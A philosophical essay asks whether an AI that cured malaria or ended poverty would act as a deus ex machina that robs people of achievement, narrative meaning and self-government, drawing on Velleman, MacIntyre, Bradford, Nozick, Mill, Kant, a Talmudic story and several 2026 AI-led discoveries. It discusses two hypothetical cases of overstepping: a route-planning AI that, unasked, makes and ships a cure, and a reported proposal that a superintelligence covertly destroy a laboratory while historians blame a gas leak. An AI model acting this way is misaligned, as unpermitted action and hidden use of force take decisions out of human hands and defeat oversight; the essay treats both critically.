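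Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, gives another reason to distrust the warning sign. He asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some from books and some he wrote himself, and none averaged as high as four out of five. He thinks utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, and homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of living at once. He thinks they also sound alien, as our world might to people from a thousand years ago, most of whom could easily have mistaken a description of it for a horrible dystopia. If nearly every better future sounds bad when described, including the one we live in, then sounding bad is only weak evidence that a future would be bad.

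Karnofsky agrees that people find meaning in overcoming challenges, so the dullness may still be a clue that a future leaves them nothing to strive for. But we can ask whether it does directly, without trying to write a novel about it.

Yudkowsky considers keeping some kinds of pain, but both options he weighs would end diseases like malaria. One is to abolish suffering altogether. The other, which he calls the path of courage, would leave people with broken legs and broken hearts but remove the pain that destroys a mind, along with "random meaningless endless sorrows like starvation or AIDS". He leans toward the path of courage but admits that he may only be afraid of the larger change.

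### Stories lived and stories told

A more radical reply is that history has no plot to spoil. The philosopher of history Louis Mink wrote that "stories are not lived but told". He held that life has no beginnings, middles or ends, and that only in the stories people tell afterward are there unfulfilled hopes and decisive battles. In *Louis Mink, "Postmodernism", and the Vocation of Historiography*, James (2010) describes him as an influential defender of the view that historical narratives are imaginative constructions and do not represent how the past actually was. If so, an AI that cured malaria could at most spoil a particular story about malaria, and the same events could be told as a different story.

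Vann (1987) explains in *Louis Mink's Linguistic Turn* that Mink also tried to make room for the claim that histories are in some sense true, so Mink wasn't saying that historians may write whatever they like.

MacIntyre (2020), in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*, an online extract from his 1981 book *After Virtue*, holds that people live stories before anyone tells them. He is tempted to reply to the claim that life has no endings, "have you never heard of death?" Andromache mourns her husband Hector in the *Iliad*, and MacIntyre says that countless real widows have lived through the same thing unnoticed by any poet. Historians can argue about whether the Roman republic ended with Caesar's death, at the battle of Philippi or with the rule of Augustus, but they all agree that it ended.

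MacIntyre also argues that an action makes sense only as part of a story. The closest he can find to human behavior without one is Samuel Johnson's notes on his travels in France, which jump from beggars to bad crossroads to five soldiers. Even these look to him like scraps of a possible story. The biologist's work fits his account, because she would have to mention the vaccine to explain why she was counting parasites.

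MacIntyre is right on the point that matters to the objection. Whether the biologist's work helped to end malaria doesn't depend on what historians write. Mink is more convincing about how events fit into a larger story. Whether the AI's cure is the climax of the history of medicine or an episode in the history of computing depends on which history someone chooses to write. So Mink's view is a problem for anyone who says the cure would be a bad ending to the human story, but not for someone who says only that it would make certain people's work pointless.

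However, MacIntyre claims only that lives have the form of stories. The objection also depends on the claim that lives go better when they follow the rules for good plots. One of MacIntyre's examples is Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury murdered by four of Henry II's knights. Medieval writers told Becket's life as a saint's legend, and an Icelandic writer told it as a saga. MacIntyre thinks it was really a tragedy, but he doesn't suggest that this made it a better life for Becket.

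He also thinks every life contains some of what critics dislike in a contrived rescue. People never know what will happen next, and they are at most co-authors of their own stories, because they enter an action they did not begin and other people limit what they can do. Each person is the main character in their own drama and has a minor part in everyone else's, so a man may be Hamlet to himself and "at best Second Murderer" to his neighbor. If this is right, the biologist would not have been the main character in the farmer's life even if her vaccine had saved the farmer's daughter.

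MacIntyre comes nearest to the objection when he discusses Franz Kafka's character K., who in *The Trial* never learns what he is accused of. MacIntyre says that a story in which someone seemed to have a part can turn into a series of episodes that make no sense. That could happen after a rescue if an AI changed people's lives by means and for reasons that nobody understood. It hasn't happened to the biologist, who understands why no one needs her vaccine.

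### Treating a life as literature

Lamarque (2004), in *On not expecting too much from narrative*, argues that very little is required for something to be a narrative. He says the more striking claims about narrative are either poorly supported or apply only to certain kinds, usually literature or fiction, which are a misleading model for the rest. "A woman worked on a vaccine, and then a machine found a cure" is a narrative on this view, but it doesn't follow that her life should meet the standards of a good novel.

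Samantha Vice, in *Literature and the Narrative Self*, considers, as literally as possible, the idea that people are characters in stories they tell about themselves. She concludes that the idea "really does mistake life for art". This mistake is easy to make. *On the Distance between Literary Narratives and Real-Life Narratives* (2007) opens by describing how readers treat characters such as Jane Eyre and Oliver Twist almost as friends, and compare events in the characters' lives with events in their own.

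Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, rejects both the claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they need to do so to live well. Philosophers and psychologists often make these claims together. Strawson offers himself as a counterexample. He remembers some of his past, but he has "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form" and no interest in what he has made of his life.

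He calls people like himself Episodic. They have little or no sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. He suggests Montaigne and Virginia Woolf as other examples. The past still shapes such people, as hours of practice shape the way a musician plays even if she remembers none of them. An Episodic biologist could value what thirty years in a laboratory had taught her to notice, and she would still have that ability after the AI's cure.

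Strawson suspects that MacIntyre and his allies are "really just talking about themselves". A critic could say the same of him. Lukić (2024) also argues that Strawson's view limits the narrative account of the self without providing a valid alternative. But even if Episodic people are rare, their existence makes it harder to claim that everyone in the biologist's position would feel a loss.

An Episodic biologist might suffer a loss without feeling it. According to narrativism, a life goes better for the person who lives it when its events connect as they do in a good story. This could be true even if she doesn't think of her life as a story, so Strawson's account of his own experience doesn't refute it. Strawson considers the idea that a life can have the unity of a story whatever the person living it thinks. He replies that the claim is trivial, because every human life has unity in this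 sense, and even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. That is a good answer to the claim that lives have the form of stories, but not to the claim that the biologist's work made no difference, which isn't trivial because it is true of only some people's work.

### Who worked and who benefits

Velleman's politician works for years and then wins the lottery himself. The objection treats humanity as a single person too, one who struggled against malaria for thousands of years and then received the cure as a windfall. But most of the people who fought malaria are dead, and many of those an AI's cure would save have not been born, so hardly anyone would have both done the work and received the cure.

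A defender of the objection has to say whose effort the AI would make pointless. The work of people who treated or prevented malaria would not become pointless. A nurse who gave out bed nets in 2005 kept children alive who are now adults, and nothing an AI does later can change that.

Any wasted effort would be that of people who worked only toward a final cure and never reached it. Some of them, like the biologist, are alive. Others died long ago, and it isn't clear that they can still lose anything. Aristotle discusses a similar puzzle in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, about a man whose descendants do well or badly after his death. He thinks it would be odd if the dead man kept switching between happiness and misery as their luck changed, but also odd if their luck never affected him. He decides that any effect must be too weak to make a happy man unhappy or an unhappy man happy. If the same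 is true of a dead researcher's work, she loses a little because it came to nothing, and gains a little because her great-grandchildren don't catch malaria.

A defender of the objection can answer that some work belongs to many generations together. Masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral often knew they would never see the spire. If a finished cathedral had dropped from the sky next to the half-built one, the living masons would have had reason to feel that their work had been for nothing, and they might have felt this on behalf of the dead masons too. Malaria vaccine research is partly like this, since each generation takes over from the last. But in the cathedral example, it is the masons who lose something. The townspeople still get a cathedral, and the baker who sold the masons bread loses only some customers.

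A defender of the objection needs more than the fact that humanity has a history to show that humanity as a whole loses something. MacIntyre accepts that groups have stories. He asks what genre the history of the Soviet Communist Party belongs to, and he describes how one story can be part of another, as the history of the Confederacy is part of that of the United States. But a group can have a story without having a welfare of its own. Velleman was concerned with what makes a life better, not just what makes a better story, and a life has to belong to someone.

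An AI rescue can't waste the work of people born after it, because they had no part in that work. They receive the cure without earning it, as they do almost everything else they inherit. Smallpox killed people for centuries before vaccination campaigns wiped it out in the late 1970s. Someone born in 1990 did nothing to bring that about, and it would be strange to tell her that her life is worse for it. A child born the year after an AI ended malaria would be in much the same position, because strangers would have finished the job before she could help. One of those strangers would be a machine, and a defender of the objection has to explain why that should matter to her.

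## Would AI stand outside the human story?

A defender of the objection can explain why it matters that a machine finished the job by going back to step 3, the claim that an AI that ended our hardships would stand outside the action of human history. The obvious reply is that people build AI. Engineers design it, factories make its chips, and it learns most of what it knows from human writing. Aristotle wanted the resolution of a plot to follow from earlier events, and an AI's cure for malaria would follow from decades of them, including the invention of the transistor and the publication of medical research.

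But people built and operated the Athenian theater's crane too, and Medea's escape is still contrived. People can also make something that does what none of them could do. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but none of them could have beaten him.

The comparison with the crane is misleading in one way. The people who build AI live in the same history as the people who catch malaria, whereas the carpenters who built the crane were not characters in the play, and within the story nobody in Corinth had anything to do with the chariot. A closer comparison would be a play whose characters spend four acts building a crane that lowers a god in the fifth. The audience would have little reason to complain that he came from nowhere. They could still complain if other characters had spent those four acts defending a mountain pass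 and the god would have won without them.

### Five tests

A rescuer can be outside the human story in some ways but not others, so it helps to test for five things separately.

AI differs in origin from a fleet of alien rescuers, because people made AI but would not have made the aliens.

A rescue is prepared if earlier events led to it, which is what Aristotle cared about. Even a rescue by aliens would pass this test if a human radio broadcast about malaria had brought them, just as smoke from the boys' fire brings the naval officer in *Lord of the Flies*. But the test doesn't require much, since the officer's arrival passes even though the boys didn't light their fire to call for help and so can't take credit for the ship.

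Whoever chooses the goal directs the work. Someone who asks a machine to end malaria has chosen the goal, even if she has no idea how the machine will achieve it.

The biologist's complaint is about contribution, meaning who did the work, including having the ideas, checking them and getting the drug to patients. She had the same goal all along, but the AI's cure used none of her work.

Breadth is how many people had any part in the rescue. If one billionaire ordered the cure from a machine, a human would have directed the rescue, but no one else would have taken part.

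Contribution is harder to judge when an AI has learned from the published record. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that the AI had read the biologist's papers along with a hundred thousand others on malaria. The cure would have arrived on the same day without her papers, or any other single author's, but it might never have arrived if none of the papers had been written. Similarly, no single voter decides an election won by a million votes. The biologist could then truthfully say that malaria researchers helped to end malaria and that she was one of them. That is less than she hoped for, but it is about as much as most scientists can say when another human makes a breakthrough.

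This argument has limits. The AI also learned from recipes and from arguments about football. The people who wrote those helped make it, but they weren't trying to cure anything, and most will never know they helped.

### Four rescuers

Suppose that malaria ends in the same year, with the same drug, in four different ways.

| Rescuer | Origin | Preparation | Direction | Contribution | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
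| Aliens who arrive by chance | Not human | None | The aliens | The aliens | Nobody |
| An AI acting unasked | Human | Yes, but for other purposes | The AI | The AI | Many people, mostly unknowingly |
| An AI directed by a few companies | Human | Yes | A few executives | Mostly the AI | Many unknowingly, a few by choice |
| An AI directed through public choice | Human | Yes | The voters | Mostly the AI | Many unknowingly, and millions by choice |

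Step 3 is plainly true of the aliens. They are the closest thing to a god lowered onto the stage by a crane, because a history of humanity up to their landing would contain no hint of them.

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI system to plan its routes, and the system, unasked, works out a cure for malaria, orders the ingredients and sends out the doses. The company would have reason to be alarmed, since a machine that does enormous favors without permission may do other things without permission. People built the system and their actions led to the cure, but only in the way that the boys' fire led to the ship, because nobody involved was trying to end malaria.

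If the head of an AI company decides to use the company's computing power on malaria instead of advertising, that decision is a human act, and a history of malaria would have to include it. People often get credit for decisions like this. A king can be remembered as the builder of a cathedral even though he never cut a stone. But masons also worked on the cathedral, and hardly any people would do the equivalent work if AI solved malaria.

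Finally, suppose every country votes on which disease the AI should work on first, and malaria wins. The farmer whose daughter survives has voted for the cure. She had no such part in the other rescues, and would have had none if the biologist's own vaccine had worked. The biologist gets a vote too, but her thirty years in the laboratory still contribute nothing. Public choice brings many more people into the story but doesn't answer the biologist's complaint.

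So step 3 is false of AI when it comes to origin and preparation. Whether it is true for direction and breadth depends on arrangements that people can still change. It is most plausible for contribution, though even there the AI's share can vary widely.

### Who did the work in four cases from 2026

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades. The best earlier method without randomness was already very close to linear.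 It took time *n* α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network and α(*n*) grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build.

Khanna and his coauthors used a model called 6.2 Astra, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. People had chosen the goal long before, and their earlier algorithms had come most of the way to it. Checking and clarifying the argument matters too, because other researchers can't build on an argument that nobody has checked or can follow. But people who spend years on an open problem hope to do more than that. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on this one.

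The work was divided almost the other way around in the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where people supplied the central ideas and machines did the checking. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing his proof means rewriting it in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) traces that goal to the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra, who proposed it about a decade after Wiles's proof, and describes a community effort that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started in 2024. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, then set dozens of AI agents to work, and in 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

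*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the human part in more detail. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University to show which statements still needed a proof. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them or the platform, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

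People still directed the second run, but they did it at the start instead of in the middle. The second team began with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas, or smaller results, from the first formalization, which AI agents had written. If later systems keep building on the work of earlier ones, people will do less and less of the preparation for a result, even though the work will still go back to Wiles.

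Preparation can also be hard to see. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that Moshkovitz had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. On the night of the release, she told him that the proof "feels like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics" and that it named earlier papers without explaining them. A computer had checked that the proof followed from accepted mathematics, but at first nobody understood how. The proof would satisfy Aristotle's rule, which is about what follows from what, but an audience that couldn't follow the steps might still feel that a god had come down. That feeling could fade as people study the proof, which can't happen with a rescue that has no explanation.

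People disagree about how much of the work behind the CRISPR-like discovery was human. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's AI with finding a similar system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, using their own judgment about what looked interesting. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

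Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on how much people contributed. According to the announcement, the scientists supplied only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to the technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

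Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the network that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. His team had studied the enzymes for four years and shared its research with Claude. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking it. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biologists cannot see them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

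Outsiders can't settle the question while Mestre's work is unpublished. If he is right, the discovery depended more on people than the announcement suggested, which makes it less of a deus ex machina. That would hardly console him, because although he would have contributed, unlike a biologist who lost the chance because the AI didn't need their work, he would have a grievance about not being credited.

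### Tool, descendant or next stage

People who describe AI as a tool, a descendant or the next stage of history all place it inside the human story, but each description assumes something different.

Calling AI a tool assumes that its user does the work, as when a biologist discovers a parasite with a microscope. That description fits Peng's first run reasonably well, since he directed the agents and had helped design their platform, but it fits the spanning tree result badly, because the people using the model said that the main ideas were not theirs.

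In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. They would inherit our culture instead of our genes, and he thought we could be proud of them. If a biologist's daughter cured malaria, nobody would call her a deus ex machina, and Moravec's view suggests treating an AI that did so the same way.

But if a daughter found a cure without using any of her mother's work, the mother's vaccine would be just as unnecessary. The biologist would probably mind less, because she had raised and loved her daughter and hadn't raised the AI. Moravec's view assumes that passing on a culture is enough to make a family, and that parents share in what their children achieve. The second assumption is doubtful even for human families, since a parent can be proud of a child's medal without having won it.

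The view also implies that, if the machines' successes count as ours, the human story could go on splendidly after the last human had died. Moravec expected humans to benefit from the machines' labor for a while and then fade away, like aged parents. People hoping for a rescue want AI to help living humans, for example by curing a sick child.

The idea of AI as history's next stage appears in essays by the heads of AI companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two from the fall of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei. Altman puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He writes that after thousands of years of progress "we have figured out how to melt sand" and make it into chips that can produce AI. Barkett argues that such passages make the decisions of particular firms and investors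 look like the natural course of history. Barkett adds that "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and that people in poor countries appear as beneficiaries who had no say in the plan.

Barkett grants that this close reading of two essays can't show how readers respond to them. The reading also fits Altman better than Amodei. In the passage Barkett relies on most, Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, "at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner. He doesn't say there that AI itself was inevitable.

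Describing AI as the next stage fully prepares for the rescue, since all of history leads up to it. It also gives everyone a part, including the farmer, who did not help build the AI. But it assumes that humanity would have reached this stage anyway. If so, the choices of the people who built the AI made no more difference to the outcome than the biologist's work did. Barkett thinks instead that particular people made those choices and could have chosen differently. On that account, the rescue has only a few human authors, and they do not include the farmer.

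## Is the complaint about story, or about achievement and self-government?

An AI that ended malaria could leave biologists with no part in the work and farmers with no say in what it did. Someone could object to both without caring about stories, because she thinks people should do difficult things for themselves and govern themselves. If those two values explain everything that bothers people about such a rescue, comparing the AI to a deus ex machina adds only a memorable name.

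One way to find out whether it adds anything more is to compare cases that are alike except in one value.

### Doing it and having it done

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that makes you feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. He thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, so something besides experience must matter to them. He then imagines further machines to supply whatever the first one lacked. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you would like to be. A result machine produces in the world "any result you would produce" and adds your contribution to any joint activity.

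The result machine is the most relevant to the biologist because its results are real. Suppose she would have ended malaria after thirty years in the laboratory, and the machine ends it on the day she would have, while she floats in the tank. The same children survive either way. If she would still rather have done the work, then she wants to end malaria herself and not only to have it ended. Nozick doesn't pursue the details, but he says the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us".

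An AI that cures malaria is only partly like Nozick's machines. The result machine gives people only what they would have produced anyway, whereas the AI might cure a disease that was beyond them. The AI's cure also leaves people in the real world, where the biologist can go on doing other things. Nozick's complaint would apply fully only if machines took over nearly everything she might do.

The result machine also can't show whether the complaint is about story. When it ends malaria in the biologist's place, she no longer does the work herself, but the story of her life changes too, because her training no longer leads to the cure. To test whether story matters, we need cases where the person does the same things but the story differs.

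### The climb and the helicopter

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the same summit is not. Tying your shoelaces isn't one either, unless you have only one arm, like a man in her example.

The product of an achievement can be worth very little. Being on top of a mountain, for example, isn't valuable in itself. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that even a very valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, doesn't account for all of the achievement's value. She explains the rest with perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Competent work exercises reason, and difficult work exercises the will.

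On this account the biologist has not achieved the end of malaria, because her work never got that far. But she exercised her will and reason for thirty years, and no machine can undo that. Bradford's theory therefore suggests that she keeps much of what makes an achievement good, whereas Velleman would say that her years of work have become superfluous. For Bradford, the bigger danger is that machines could later leave the biologist nothing difficult that is worth doing. That would be a loss even if her life had made a perfect story until then.

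Bradford considers the objection that her theory implies that people should wash their clothes by hand. She replies that many people bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better, so difficulty seems to have some value, but that other reasons often outweigh it. She also counts raising a family as an achievement, and by that standard the AI's cure protects the farmer's achievement as well as her daughter.

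*Not Always Worth the Effort* argues that Bradford's theory focuses too narrowly on the will and that achievements can exercise any of a range of human capacities. If difficulty is essential, an AI that makes a biologist's work easier also makes it less of an achievement, even if every important idea is hers. On the broader view, she could achieve just as much with less effort.

In the undergraduate thesis *Challenging Utopia*, Sharpe (2023) distinguishes the value of a task's product from the value someone finds in doing it. Taking out the garbage usually has only the first kind, and building a sandcastle only the second. Vaccine research now has both. If an AI found the cure, a biologist could still do the research for pleasure, but its results would matter less, making it more like building a sandcastle.

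### Cutting the link between effort and outcome

Danaher's severance problem is about whether effort makes any difference to the world. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, sets out the argument as Danaher gives it:

1. People can flourish and find meaning only if their actions have some significant connection to how their own lives and the world turn out.
2. The widespread availability of automating technologies severs that connection.
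3. So it undermines people's capacity to flourish and live meaningful lives.

The first premise requires only *some* significant connection. If malaria ended, the biologist would lose one such connection, but the rest of her life would be unaffected. Even if an AI ended all disease and poverty, people would still have children to raise, towns to run and friends to look after. So the argument is much stronger against automating everything than against a rescue from disease and poverty.

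*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who found the match sad and said AlphaGo's victory did not feel like a win for humanity, as it does "when we conquer a disease". Her comparison assumes that people conquer the disease. If an AI conquered malaria, she might feel the same sadness, but there would also be many saved lives to be glad about.

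Danaher and Nyholm judge achievements by the value of the outcome, the person's contribution to it, the effort and sacrifice it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. They argue that automation often leaves people with lesser achievements even when they keep their jobs. They compare workers who maintain a machine to a touring musician's road crew, and say that workers who follow a machine's instructions lose the chance to be creative.

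This seems too hard on some of the people who would carry out a rescue. Suppose an AI tells a nurse which villages need its malaria drug, and she carries it to one of them on foot during a flood. She didn't invent the drug or plan the route. But the drug saves a child, her contribution is large, the trip is exhausting and she volunteered for it. By Danaher and Nyholm's four standards, that is a considerable achievement.

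Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, holds that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. But he worries that automating life in general could turn people into "passive recipients of well-being". He considers merging people with machines, but prefers that they pursue their projects in virtual worlds. A hard-won victory in a virtual world wouldn't change how malaria ended or improve the plot of human history. If such a victory could make up for what automation takes away, then people lost achievement rather than a good story.

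### Freedom from other people's hands

In his 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, Mill asks whether a free country should help another people overthrow its own rulers. As a general rule, he says no. If people don't love liberty enough to win it from oppressors at home, the liberty others give them "will have nothing real, nothing permanent". He argues that people become attached to what they have fought for, and that without this attachment they will soon lose their liberty to some general or group of conspirators.

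Mill's argument is a prediction about consequences. Suppose two countries have the same free constitution, and after a hundred years it is equally secure in both and their citizens are equally devoted to it. One won its freedom in a revolution, and the other received it from a foreign army. Mill's argument gives no reason to prefer the first, because nothing he feared has happened in the second.

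Mill judged real interventions by their results too. Britain intervened in Portugal just when the popular party seemed about to defeat the government, stopping the conflict at its climax much as a deus ex machina might. Mill admits that this looked bad at the time, but he calls it "a really healing measure" because the leaders of the rebellion were ministers within a few years.

Mill also makes an exception for people held down by a foreign army, since they may love liberty and still be too weak to win. He thinks England should have offered to help the Hungarians when Russia joined Austria in crushing their revolt. Malaria is more like the Russian army than like a tyrant at home, because failing to defeat a parasite doesn't show that parents care too little about their children. Mill's warning applies better to an AI that ended poverty by giving countries new governments, which might not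 last if the citizens had no practice running them.

Anyone who borrows Mill's argument has to deal with his view, in the same essay, that the rule protected only "civilized" nations. He wrote that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would fit them to become one. Someone who wanted a superintelligence to govern humanity for our own good could reason the same way, treating all humans as barbarians.

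Kant comes closer to valuing self-reliance whatever its consequences. The third thesis of his *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) is that nature wants human beings to have no happiness or perfection except what they create by their own reason. Nature gave them hands instead of horns or claws, he says, and no ready-made knowledge, as if it cared more about their self-esteem than their well-being and wanted humanity alone to "have the credit" for any happiness it reached.

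Suppose one humanity works its way to happiness and another receives equally great and lasting happiness from visiting aliens. Mill would have no complaint about the second case, but on Kant's view the second humanity would lack credit for its happiness, rather than a good plot. Humanity could claim at least some credit for an AI's cure, because humans used their own reason to build the AI.

Kant's thesis is about the species, so the individual's share doesn't matter much to him here. He finds it strange that earlier generations labor on a building that only the last will live in, but he accepts this because individuals die and the species continues. The farmer who benefits from the work of engineers she never met is in the same position as that last generation.

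Kant's argument assumes that nature does nothing in vain, and so must have given humans reason for a purpose. Readers who don't think nature has purposes need another reason to accept the thesis. Treating the thesis as advice about what help to refuse is also risky. Guyer (2012), in *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness*, warns that Kant's aim in the essay is hard to interpret because the opening pages don't clearly explain why he sets out his propositions.

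Kant has more to offer against a machine that governs. In his sixth thesis, he says that people need a master to make them obey the law, but that any master is human and so needs a master too. He doesn't consider whether a perfectly just machine could solve this problem, and says the master can come "only from the human race". In the fifth thesis, he says humankind itself has to achieve a just constitution.

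### The voice from heaven

Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* presents a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, in which rabbis refuse to let a voice from heaven settle a dispute. Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree about whether an oven cut into segments, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. After failing to persuade them, he calls on miracles. A carob tree moves a hundred cubits, a stream flows backward and the walls of the study hall lean inward. Finally, the voice announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the law at Mount Sinai, including the rule that the majority decides. The prophet Elijah later reports that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

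None of the sages says the voice is mistaken. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2024), a religious academy, reads the story as favoring the majority's position even when that position contradicts the truth as heaven sees it. On that reading, the sages give up a correct answer to decide for themselves.

They object only to an outsider deciding a case that has become theirs, not to gifts from outside. The law they are interpreting came from heaven, and they cite it to justify overruling heaven. By the same reasoning, people could accept a cure from an AI and still refuse to let it govern them.

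The majority looks worse in the rest of the story. The sages ostracize Rabbi Eliezer, and when he weeps, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are damaged. The head of the sages later dies after Eliezer prays. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who says that God accepts majority rule but not as a justification for causing pain. The story therefore gives little support to a majority that votes to keep a malaria cure from the sick.

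For the Vox essay *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, Samuel (2025) put the story to two AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio agreed with Rabbi Joshua that even a god-like intelligence shouldn't decide for people what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence, once people can build one safely, that would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and then act on that. He suggested that it might best act as a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody would have to choose whether to obey it. For example, it might destroy a laboratory in North Korea without telling anyone.

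Suppose an AI secretly used force and historians blamed a gas leak. Their history would be coherent and contain no deus ex machina, but people would have lost control over a decision to use force. Anyone who finds this worse than an AI openly offering help is worried about self-government. A defender of the objection could fairly reply that the AI was still a deus ex machina in the true history, even though the published history leaves it out.

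Samuel also interviewed the philosopher Ruth Chang, who studies hard choices, in which no option is best. One example is a woman who wants to become both a nun and a mother. Chang fears that people's sensitivity to values would wither if machines made most of their decisions. But the choice between having malaria and not having it isn't hard in her sense, because one option is clearly better. An opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post on the same Talmudic story argues that human deliberation has value even when it doesn't reach the correct answer, but that this is no reason to reject superior tools.

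Keeping people in control of decisions may take more than building AI that does what they intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such an AI can still reduce people's control over the future, because it also influences what they intend. In their simulations, AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They want developers to treat preserving human agency as a separate goal from usefulness.

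Their standard concerns the choices that people will still be able to make. A population could meet it the day after being rescued, even if it had contributed nothing to the rescue. Meeting it would partly answer Yudkowsky's old complaint that the Minds had become the main characters, since people would at least be running their own affairs.

### Two histories that differ only in plot

To isolate the story, suppose malaria ends in two histories that match in welfare, achievement and self-government.

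In both cases, researchers work on a vaccine for a century and get stuck because it spoils in the heat. A chemist then finds a compound that keeps it stable, and her team spends five hard years purifying and testing it. Voters fund the work and decide who should get the vaccine first. Malaria ends in the same year in both cases, after killing the same number of people.

The histories differ only in where the compound comes from. In one, it comes from the bark of a tree in the laboratory's courtyard. The founder planted the tree for shade in the first year, and three generations of researchers have eaten lunch under it. In the other, the tree is ordinary, and the compound comes from a meteorite that lands in the courtyard one night without hurting anybody.

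The achievement is the same because turning the compound into a working vaccine is equally difficult and takes equal competence in both cases. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as a real achievement despite the luck involved, so the meteorite's lucky arrival doesn't disqualify the chemist. The founder gets no extra credit because she planted the tree for shade, and under Kauppinen's desert factor she would get none for what happened to be in its bark.

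The tree would make a better novel, because the solution is there from the first chapter. If it also makes a better history for people to live in, narrative value contributes something that achievement and self-government can't.

One reason to say so is that many people would probably pick the tree if they gave up nothing by choosing it. Another is that the discovery changes what is true of earlier events. Once the chemist tests the bark, it becomes true that the founder planted the tree that would help to end malaria, and that researchers had sat for a century under a tree that held the answer. Rosati would call this a narrative relation, since a later event has changed the meaning of earlier ones. The meteorite doesn't change the meaning of the founder's first spring in this way.

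Nozick (1989) goes further and gives the shape of a life weight of its own, beyond breaking ties. He thinks most people would accept somewhat less total happiness to have a life that improves instead of one that declines. But both of these histories improve at the same rate, so his view makes it more plausible that shape can matter without showing that the difference between them does.

On the other hand, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because of the meteorite. The researchers do the same work, and the same patients recover. The founder is long dead and never meant her tree to cure anything.

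The preference for the tree also depends on details that don't seem to affect anyone's welfare. Suppose the meteorite had landed in the laboratory's first year, and the researchers had used it as a doorstop ever since. It would then seem almost as good an ending as the tree, even though the rock still comes from space and does the same good on the same day. The main change is that the reader already knows about the rock, which improves the story but doesn't help the patients.

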